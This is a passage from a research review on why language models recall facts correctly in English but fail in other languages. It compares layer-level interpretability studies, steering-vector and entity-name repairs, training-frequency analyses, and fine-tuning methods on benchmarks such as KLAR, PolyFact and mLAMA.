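The studies used different models and languages, and they also picked their errors differently.

| | LLaMA2-7B | BLOOM-560M | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages besides English | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Accuracy in English (%) | 81.4 | 46.8 | 61.3 |
| Average accuracy in the other languages (%) | 70.6 | 42.6 | 21.3 |
| Form of the prompt | Question, then "The answer is:" | The same | Unfinished sentence |
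| Errors examined | Right in English, wrong in another language | The same | All wrong answers outside English |
| Evidence | Average rankings across the layers | The same | Share of errors with the right English answer at layer 21 |

The choice of which errors to study probably matters most. Wang and colleagues kept only facts that the model knew in English, which removed most cases where the model lacked the fact altogether. The remaining errors are therefore bound to include a larger share of failures late in the model. This selection makes sense for studying inconsistency between languages, but it rules out conclusions about errors in general.

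By a rough calculation, the filter can account for a large part of the disagreement, but most errors would still have started earlier on Lu and colleagues' measure. Llama-3.2-3B gets about 79 of every 100 prompts outside English wrong, and 17 of those errors are late failures. It also gets about 39 of every 100 facts wrong in English. If it misses all of those in the other languages too, only 40 of the 79 errors concern facts that it knows in English. Even if all 17 late failures are among those 40, the share of late failures rises from 22 to about 43 per cent.

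Baseline accuracy matters for a similar reason. LLaMA2 gets 54 per cent right in Chinese, while Llama-3.2-3B gets 2 per cent on a different test. A model that usually processes the question correctly and retrieves the fact will fail mostly at the end, but one that is nearly always wrong can fail at any stage. The prompt's wording may account for some of the difference, since "The answer is:" makes it clear that a short answer should follow.

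The two results are therefore compatible. Wang and colleagues show that a model can reach the right answer midway through its layers and then lose it, and that this is typical of questions it can answer in English. Lu and colleagues show that in a small model with poor accuracy, this is the less common kind of failure.

### Repairs as tests of the cause

If the last layers cause the error, skipping them should help. Wang and colleagues tried this with a *linear shortcut*, a single map that predicts the model's final vector directly from an earlier one:

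final vector ≈ W·h + b

Each language had its own map, calculated from 25 correctly answered questions per relation. The map replaced the model's own computation from layer 30 onward in LLaMA2 and from layer 21 onward in BLOOM. Average accuracy rose from 71.5 to 76.1 per cent in LLaMA2 and from 43.2 to 51.7 per cent in BLOOM.

This removed roughly one error in six or seven. English also gained, by 3.7 points in LLaMA2 and by 11.4 in BLOOM, the largest gain of any BLOOM language. LLaMA2's middle layers already favour English words, so an English question should involve little change of language at the end. Some of the improvement must therefore have another cause, and perhaps the map steers the model towards the kind of answer used in KLAR. The best evidence for a language problem is that LLaMA2 gained about twice as much in Chinese and Japanese (7.5 and 7.4 points) as in English.

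The researchers also chose the starting layer and the strength of each map by searching for the most accurate settings. They mention no separate set of questions for this search, so the gains may be slightly overstated. In LLaMA2, the shortcut begins two layers after the change of language does, so it bypasses only the end of the process.

Lu and colleagues tried to repair both kinds of failure by adding vectors while the model ran. For the late failures, they first asked the model outright to translate the answers from English. It managed 56.1 per cent, far more than it got right as facts, so it often had the word it needed. They then calculated a *translation vector*:

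translation vector = average vector during translation − average vector during recall

Adding this to the last token at layer 21 is meant to make the model more likely to use the route it uses when asked to translate. The share of correct English answers that became correct final answers rose from 39.6 to 67.7 per cent, averaged over the five languages.

For the early failures, they made a *recall vector* by averaging the model's vectors over prompts that began with five solved examples. They doubled this vector and added it at layer 3. The table gives accuracy on the test questions.

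| Language | Unaltered model | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4 | 24.7 | 36.3 | 41.8 |
| Japanese | 6.5 | 19.5 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
| Korean | 10.5 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| French | 46.4 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Spanish | 36.2 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| English | 61.3 | 58.9 | 72.2 | 63.7 |

Lu and colleagues report an average gain of 19 points from using the two vectors together. The recall vector helped more than the translation vector in every language except French, as expected if most failures happen early. It also made the model use the English recall heads again, as shown by the drop in accuracy when those heads were switched off.

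It is less clear what the recall vector supplies. It raised accuracy by 11 points even in English, so it does more than make up for a foreign language. It comes from prompts with solved examples, which mainly show a model what sort of answer to give. Putting five examples directly in the prompt worked better than adding the vectors. In a fair number of the early failures, the model may therefore have had the fact but not treated the sentence as a question about it. The translation vector also seems to do more than translate. Adding it made the right English answer rank first more often, and in some cases "mammals" replaced a useless top word such as "WHAT".

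Both groups also tried translating the question into English and the answer back, and both found that this worked less well than their own repair. In one failure that Lu and colleagues report, the model mistranslated a Chinese question about the original language of the novel *Notre-Dame de Paris* as a question about the cathedral and answered "Latin".

### Do larger models fail in the same places?

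Nobody appears to have repeated Lu and colleagues' count on a much larger model, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 test parts of their explanation.

The closest study, *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026), applied the logit lens to OLMo-2, a mostly English model with seven billion parameters. In a Spanish example, "London" ranked high in the later layers while "Londres" stayed low. This resembles the Canadian case, except that Toronto is the wrong city, while "London" is the right city in the wrong language and a lenient marker would accept it.

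On KLAR, the model most often failed by giving incoherent answers, such as random numbers, the word "what" or a mixture of languages. The next most common failure depended on the script. In languages written in Latin letters, and in Russian, the model tended to give the right answer in English, while in languages such as Chinese it more often gave the wrong fact in the right language. Failures to switch language late in the model and failures to find the fact earlier may therefore be common in different groups of languages, which would be another reason why studies that test different languages disagree.

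Von Rad and colleagues then trained the model on questions asked in 12 languages, rewarding correct answers in the language requested and adding a bonus if all 12 were right. On KLAR, average accuracy rose from 24.6 to 33.0 per cent in seven of the training languages and from 13.3 to 19.2 per cent in ten languages outside the training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts changed these scores by only +1.3 and −0.3 points. Learning new facts can't easily explain the gains in languages outside the training, so the model probably had some of the facts already. However, most of the improvement came from fewer incoherent answers, so it is weak evidence about the effect of changing the language.

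Other work supports the idea of shared middle layers. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) removed facts from Llama-3.1 by changing layer 9 or layer 16, using examples in English, Spanish and Portuguese. An internal measure of recall for those facts also fell in German and French, from about 27 per cent to below 2. Changing layer 30 did not affect the measure, but it could not have done so if the measure reads earlier layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which altering a few features in the final layers made a model answer in a different language from the prompt.

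Larger models seem to improve most at the last step, turning a meaning into the right word. Bafna and colleagues repeated their word-translation test for four of their language pairs on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. It found the right meaning midway about as often as the 8-billion-parameter version, but turned it into the right word more often. A large share of its failures still happened at the last step. That share is probably lower for questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?", because they require recalling a fact and translating a word does not.

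*LinguaMap* (2026) reports that Qwen-3-32B's internal representations stay close to English across its layers, and that the model often gives an accurate answer in the wrong language. In Meng and colleagues' reading tests with two texts, Gemma-3 27B answered Arabic, Chinese and Russian questions in the wrong language more often when the texts were in a different language from the question, though this was never the main source of its errors.

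Outsiders can measure only the answers of the strongest models. *NaijaFacts* (2026) asked about British and American facts in English and four languages of Nigeria (Pidgin, Yorùbá, Igbo and Hausa). Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 scored between 6 points lower and 3 points higher in the Nigerian languages than in English, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost 28 to 32 points, about two thirds of their English scores. If the failures the 2025 studies found inside small models also occur in the two strongest, they have little effect on accuracy for facts of this kind.

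## Do the errors come from unmatched names or from facts learned in only some languages?

Studies of a model's layers can locate the point at which an answer goes wrong, whether late in the run or earlier, during recall. They don't explain what training did to make the model fail there. Researchers have proposed two causes:

- *Unmatched names*: the model has not linked the names that an entity has in different languages. If it never connected 加拿大 with "Canada", a Chinese question can't reach what it learned about Canada from English text.
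- *Uneven learning*: the model learned each fact mainly in the languages whose text repeated it often. A fact that is common in English and rare in Chinese is then weak or missing in Chinese.

The two causes overlap. A model can answer a Chinese question about a fact it learned only in English if it links the Chinese and English names. Learning facts in only some languages therefore causes the most errors when the model hasn't matched the names.

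### Can models translate the names?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested the idea of unmatched names on 12 models from the LLaMA, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They used all 2,619 KLAR facts in 17 languages, which form 136 pairs. For each pair, they measured consistency as the overlap of correct answers, and entity alignment as the model's skill at translating names. After three solved examples, such as フランス to "France", the model had to translate the subject of a fact and, separately, its object:

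alignment = (share right from language A to B + share right from B to A) / 2

In every model, the two measures rose and fell together across the 136 pairs. The correlation with consistency was above 0.7 for subjects and above 0.5 for objects. But uneven learning across languages would produce the same pattern, so the correlation doesn't show that unmatched names cause the errors. A model trained on little Hebrew text will probably know few Hebrew names and few facts in Hebrew.

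Counts for individual facts are more informative. Liu and colleagues called a fact aligned if the model could translate its subject or its object in at least one direction. In this table, a failure is any fact the model did not get right in both languages. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Model | Facts right in both languages (%) | Aligned facts (%) | Failures in which no name was aligned (%) |
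|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 64 | over 99 | about 1 |
| LLaMA 8B | 60 | 99 | about 1 |
| OLMo 13B | 24 | 88 | about 15 |
| OLMo 1B | 12 | 59 | about 45 |

In the multilingual models, a complete failure to match names accounts for hardly any of the errors. It could account for a good share in the OLMo models, which trained mainly on English. The test for matching names is lenient, though, because a model passes if it can translate a Chinese name into English, even if it can't do the reverse, which it may need for the answer.

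### Putting the English name in the question

Liu and colleagues then changed the questions in two ways. In one version they replaced the subject's name with the English one, so that a Japanese question about フランス contained "France" instead. In the other they kept the Japanese name and added "(France)" after it. The scores are averages in per cent.

| Model | Accuracy, original | English name replaces | English name added | Consistency, original | English name added |
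|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 73 | 75 | 76 | 78 | 83 |
| LLaMA 8B | 71 | 75 | 76 | 74 | 82 |
| Qwen 8B | 65 | 68 | 69 | 67 | 73 |
| OLMo 13B | 43 | 54 | 56 | 39 | 55 |
| OLMo 1B | 27 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 28 |

Adding the English name raised accuracy and consistency in all 12 models. It removed about one error in nine for Gemma 12B and nearly one in four for OLMo 13B. The gains were largest in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Spanish names helped almost as much as English ones, but replacing the subject with its Japanese name cut OLMo 13B's accuracy from 43 to 27 per cent.

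This is the best evidence that the errors come from unmatched names, because the model's stored facts were the same in every version. But an English name can also help in other ways. It may push the model towards the recall route it uses for English questions, and Liu and colleagues compare the name with the vectors that Lu and colleagues added inside a model. The name may also reveal the answer, since some product names contain the manufacturer's name.

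Most of the gap remained even with English names added. OLMo 7B then averaged 47 per cent, whereas von Rad and colleagues measured 63 per cent for the same model in English on KLAR. They marked answers slightly differently.

*mLUKE* tried a related remedy on encoders in 2021. It continued XLM-R's training on Wikipedia in 24 languages and gave each of 1.2 million entities one vector shared by all the languages, whereas XLM-K learned to match descriptions. For a test question, a program could look up the subject's name and add the entity's vector to the input, so the model itself no longer had to link the name to the entity.

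On mLAMA, with closed lists of answers, the model filled 26.1 per cent of the blanks correctly from words alone, averaged over nine languages. Accuracy rose to 33.2 per cent when the model chose the answer from the entity vectors instead, and to 44.9 per cent when the subject's vector was added. The test left out questions whose answers had no entity vector, which may make the method look more accurate than it is.

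Language links can explain only a small part of that rise. The score also rose by 16 points in English, from 31.3 to 47.5, where the model had no foreign name to match, compared with an average of 19 points in the other eight languages. Most of the gain probably comes from the entity vectors, which identify the subject exactly and may also hold facts.

The vectors also changed which wrong answers the model gave. When it had to answer in French where organisations were founded, 99 per cent of its wrong answers from words alone were "Allemagne" (Germany). With entity vectors, the most common wrong answer was Sweden, at 30 per cent. The number of wrong answers fell only from 918 to 895, so the vectors removed a bias towards Germany but gave the model almost no new facts.

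On MLQA, entity vectors raised F1 by 0.1 points when the question and text were in the same language and by 1.6 points when they were in different languages. We would expect this small difference if the vectors help match names.

### How often the model met each fact

The evidence for uneven learning comes mainly from a model whose training text researchers can search. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* followed OLMo-7B, which trained mostly on English, through 400,000 training steps, or about 1.7 trillion tokens. The researchers tested about 120 saved versions of the model on KLAR questions in 12 languages. For each fact, they also counted the training documents that contain both the subject and the object.

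English accuracy reached about 80 per cent after 50,000 steps and then hardly changed. Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off much earlier and at much lower accuracy, while Catalan, French, Spanish and Turkish kept improving. Script seemed to matter more than language family. Greek stalled early even though it is related to English, while Turkish, which is unrelated but uses the Latin alphabet, kept improving.

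The model was more likely to recall a fact that appeared in more documents. Across all languages, the correlation between the logarithm of the number of documents and the probability of a correct answer was 0.95 by step 30,000 and 0.93 at the end of training. In Russian, the model almost always recalled facts that appeared in more than 1,000 documents.

Such a correlation describes average recall at each frequency and is much less useful for predicting single facts. The researchers chose a frequency threshold for each language and predicted that the model would recall every fact at or above it. These predictions were right for 60 to 84 per cent of facts, which the paper treats as strong. They can be compared, using the paper's counts, with a simpler rule that makes the same prediction for every fact. The table leaves out facts whose names have the same spelling in another of the 12 languages.

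| Language | Facts | Recalled | Recalled but below the threshold | Threshold rule right (%) | Same prediction every time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1,197 | 210 | 209 | 83 | 82 |
| Chinese | 1,192 | 313 | 296 | 75 | 74 |
| Russian | 1,084 | 336 | 319 | 70 | 69 |
| Spanish | 933 | 497 | 106 | 59 | 53 |
| English | 914 | 747 | 7 | 82 | 82 |

In Arabic, the best frequency threshold identified only one fact that the model recalled. It scores 83 per cent only because the model gets most Arabic questions wrong. Frequency clearly matters on average, but it hardly helps to predict which of the rarer facts a model will recall.

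The researchers attribute most of the recalled facts below the threshold to transfer from English. The model's internal vectors for a question and its English version were closer for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong. This difference appeared after about 50,000 steps. Ukrainian was an exception, and the researchers suspect its facts transferred from Russian instead.

Some of these answers may be guesses, because they cluster in relations with few possible answers, such as continent and religion. Facts below the threshold aren't always rare either, since the Arabic threshold was 3,485 documents. In any case, there were few such answers. The model recalled about 80 per cent of the facts in English and 18 per cent in Arabic, so it failed to recall in Arabic most of what it knew in English. This favours the explanation that facts are learned in only some languages, though the evidence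 comes from one model, and the researchers did not alter the training text to test the cause.

### Right answers with no source in the language

In *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) looked more closely at guessing by testing multilingual BERT and XLM-R on mLAMA in 53 languages. They told each model how many blanks to fill. Multilingual BERT got 19.1 per cent right in English, 16.9 in Italian, 12.1 in Afrikaans and 1.3 in Japanese.

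The amount of training text explains only part of these differences. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.51 with the size of a language's Wikipedia abstracts and −0.81 with the number of tokens in the answers, so longer answers went with lower scores. On one-token answers, the model scored 15.3 per cent in both Japanese and Italian, although only 126 Japanese answers were that short. Much of the Japanese gap therefore seems to come from its longer answers.

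For the facts that multilingual BERT got right, Zhao and colleagues compared the neurons that were most active in each language and checked whether the subject and object appeared together in that language's Wikipedia. They describe three kinds of fact:

- *Language-independent* facts use different neurons in different languages, as if the model had learned them separately.
- *Shared* facts use similar neurons, and each language's Wikipedia contains them.
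- *Transferred* facts are missing from the language's Wikipedia, but the model recalls them anyway.

For "William Pitt the Younger used to work in ___", the active neurons were similar in English and German and similar in Indonesian and Malay, but they differed between the two pairs. The model therefore seems to hold at least two copies of this fact, one shared by English and German and another by Indonesian and Malay.

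Many of the apparently transferred facts were easy to guess, either because the subject's name contains the answer, as in "Sega Sports R&D is owned by Sega", or because a person's name suggests a country or language. After Zhao and colleagues set these aside, some facts remained in languages such as Albanian, Slovenian and Galician, for example that *Crime & Punishment* first aired on NBC. They conclude that transfer happens but is limited. Even this may overstate transfer, because their search looked for exact names and could miss facts in languages that change the endings of names. The result favours the explanation that facts are learned in only some languages, and it suggests that some of the apparent transfer in OLMo-7B was also guesswork.

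### Training a model to agree with itself

If a model simply lacks a fact in Japanese, practice on other facts shouldn't supply it. PolyFact, the dataset that von Rad and colleagues built in 2026, gives a way to test this. It turns 58,807 Wikidata facts into multiple-choice questions in 12 languages, including Swahili and Bengali. They used it to compare four kinds of training on OLMo-2 and on Qwen-2.5, a more multilingual model, each with seven billion parameters:

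- *Fine-tuning* shows the model the right answer in each language.
- *DCO* trains it to give the options similar probabilities whatever the language.
- *CM-Align* uses the model's English answers as the standard for the other languages.
- *GRPO* rewards right answers, with a bonus when all 12 languages are right.

The table gives each model's original scores and the change in points. RankC measures agreement between whole rankings of the answers. On KLAR the model has no options to choose from. The last column covers ten languages that were not in the training.

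| Model and training | PolyFact accuracy, nine larger languages | PolyFact agreement (RankC) | KLAR accuracy, training languages | KLAR accuracy, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, original | 46.7 | 57.3 | 24.6 | 13.3 |
| Fine-tuning | +4.1 | −0.6 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| DCO | +0.9 | +5.9 | +6.3 | +4.0 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 | +1.6 | +11.8 | +8.9 |
| GRPO | +2.7 | −0.1 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| Qwen-2.5, original | 54.2 | 62.4 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
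| Fine-tuning | +6.9 | +3.3 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| DCO | +5.2 | +5.9 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +2.9 | +1.1 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| GRPO | +5.2 | +1.6 | +9.4 | +8.2 |

Accuracy and agreement often did not improve together. In Qwen, DCO improved agreement more than any other method but did not improve results on KLAR. In OLMo, DCO raised the share of facts answered correctly in all 12 languages from 1.7 to 6.4 per cent, but it also raised the share answered consistently wrong from 1.5 to 4.1 per cent. GRPO raised OLMo's accuracy on KLAR without improving the agreement of its PolyFact rankings.

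The gains in untrained languages are evidence against the simplest form of uneven learning, in which the fact is missing. They are weaker evidence about unmatched names, because most of GRPO's gain in OLMo came from fewer incoherent answers. Von Rad and colleagues also trained both models on translated TED talks, which should give them practice matching names across languages. Accuracy on KLAR fell by 5 to 12 points, probably because the training disrupted how the models write answers.

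Names caused some of the errors after GRPO. Relations whose answers are proper nouns make up 55 per cent of KLAR, but they accounted for 76 per cent of the French questions that OLMo began to get wrong and 73 per cent of the Spanish ones. The model tended to give the English name, which is the wrong form, but it may still encode the fact.

### Steering the answers

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (July 2026) mainly measured whether models give the same answers in different languages, rather than whether the answers are true. It tested Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B and Llama 4 Maverick with questions about seven relations in English, German, Spanish, Bulgarian, Korean and Swedish. Each model answered every question ten times at each of two randomness settings. GPT-5.1 converted the answers to a standard English form, and the study compared how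 often each answer came up in different languages. It measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when a model gives the same mix of answers in two languages and 1 when the two sets of answers have none in common.

The average distance ranged from 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. By question type, it was 0.13 for capitals and about 0.40 for occupations and cities of origin. Many of these questions have more than one true answer, so answers in two languages can differ without either being wrong. The chess player Boris Spassky, for instance, held both Russian and French citizenship.

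The study then tested three ways to make Gemma answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian: an instruction to take the perspective of a typical person from the country, a steering vector added inside the model, and a small trained add-on. These are the distances to the target language on one of three sets of test questions, where lower is closer.

| Target language | Unaltered | Instruction | Steering vector | Trained add-on |
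|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.490 | 0.504 | 0.501 |
| German | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.436 | 0.458 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 | 0.462 |

The Spanish changes were not statistically significant, and each test set covered only about 25 subjects. The steering vectors also worsened some answers about ordinary subjects. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector made answers worse for 182 of these subjects and better for 36, by the study's measure. The instruction had little effect on answers about ordinary facts.

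Agreement rose here, though the published results don't show whether accuracy did. Moving English answers towards Bulgarian ones could also introduce mistakes from the Bulgarian answers. But an instruction can't add facts to the weights, so Gemma must already have been able to give many of these answers in English. For this set of questions, the language of the prompt seems to affect which stored answer the model gives, and neither unmatched names nor missing facts explains that well.

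### Would either cause produce a related-attribute error?

None of these six studies counted related-attribute errors separately. KLAR, PolyFact and the steering questions contain no dates, so a model can't mistake a birth year for a death year. PolyFact draws its wrong options from other answers to the same relation, so a question about where somebody died offers places where other people died and includes the person's own birthplace only by coincidence.

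The examples in Zhao and colleagues come closest to answering this question. Given extra blanks, a model completed "Surinder Khanna was born in" with "Delhi, India", although the expected answer was only the city. The model could supply both the city and the country, and the number of blanks affected which it gave.

A related-attribute error is some evidence that unmatched names are not the cause. When LLaMA2 named Toronto as Canada's capital in Chinese, it must have recognised 加拿大 (Canada) well enough to pick a Canadian city. A model that had failed to match the name would be more likely to give a city from another country, or nonsense. The exception is a name that contains a clue to the answer, such as a surname that suggests a nationality.

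Uneven learning could easily produce the error. Chinese text may mention Canada with Toronto more often than with Ottawa, and the model may have learned the stronger association. The researchers who tracked OLMo-7B counted only documents that contained the right answer. They could test this explanation directly by using the same method to count documents that pair the subject with the wrong answer.
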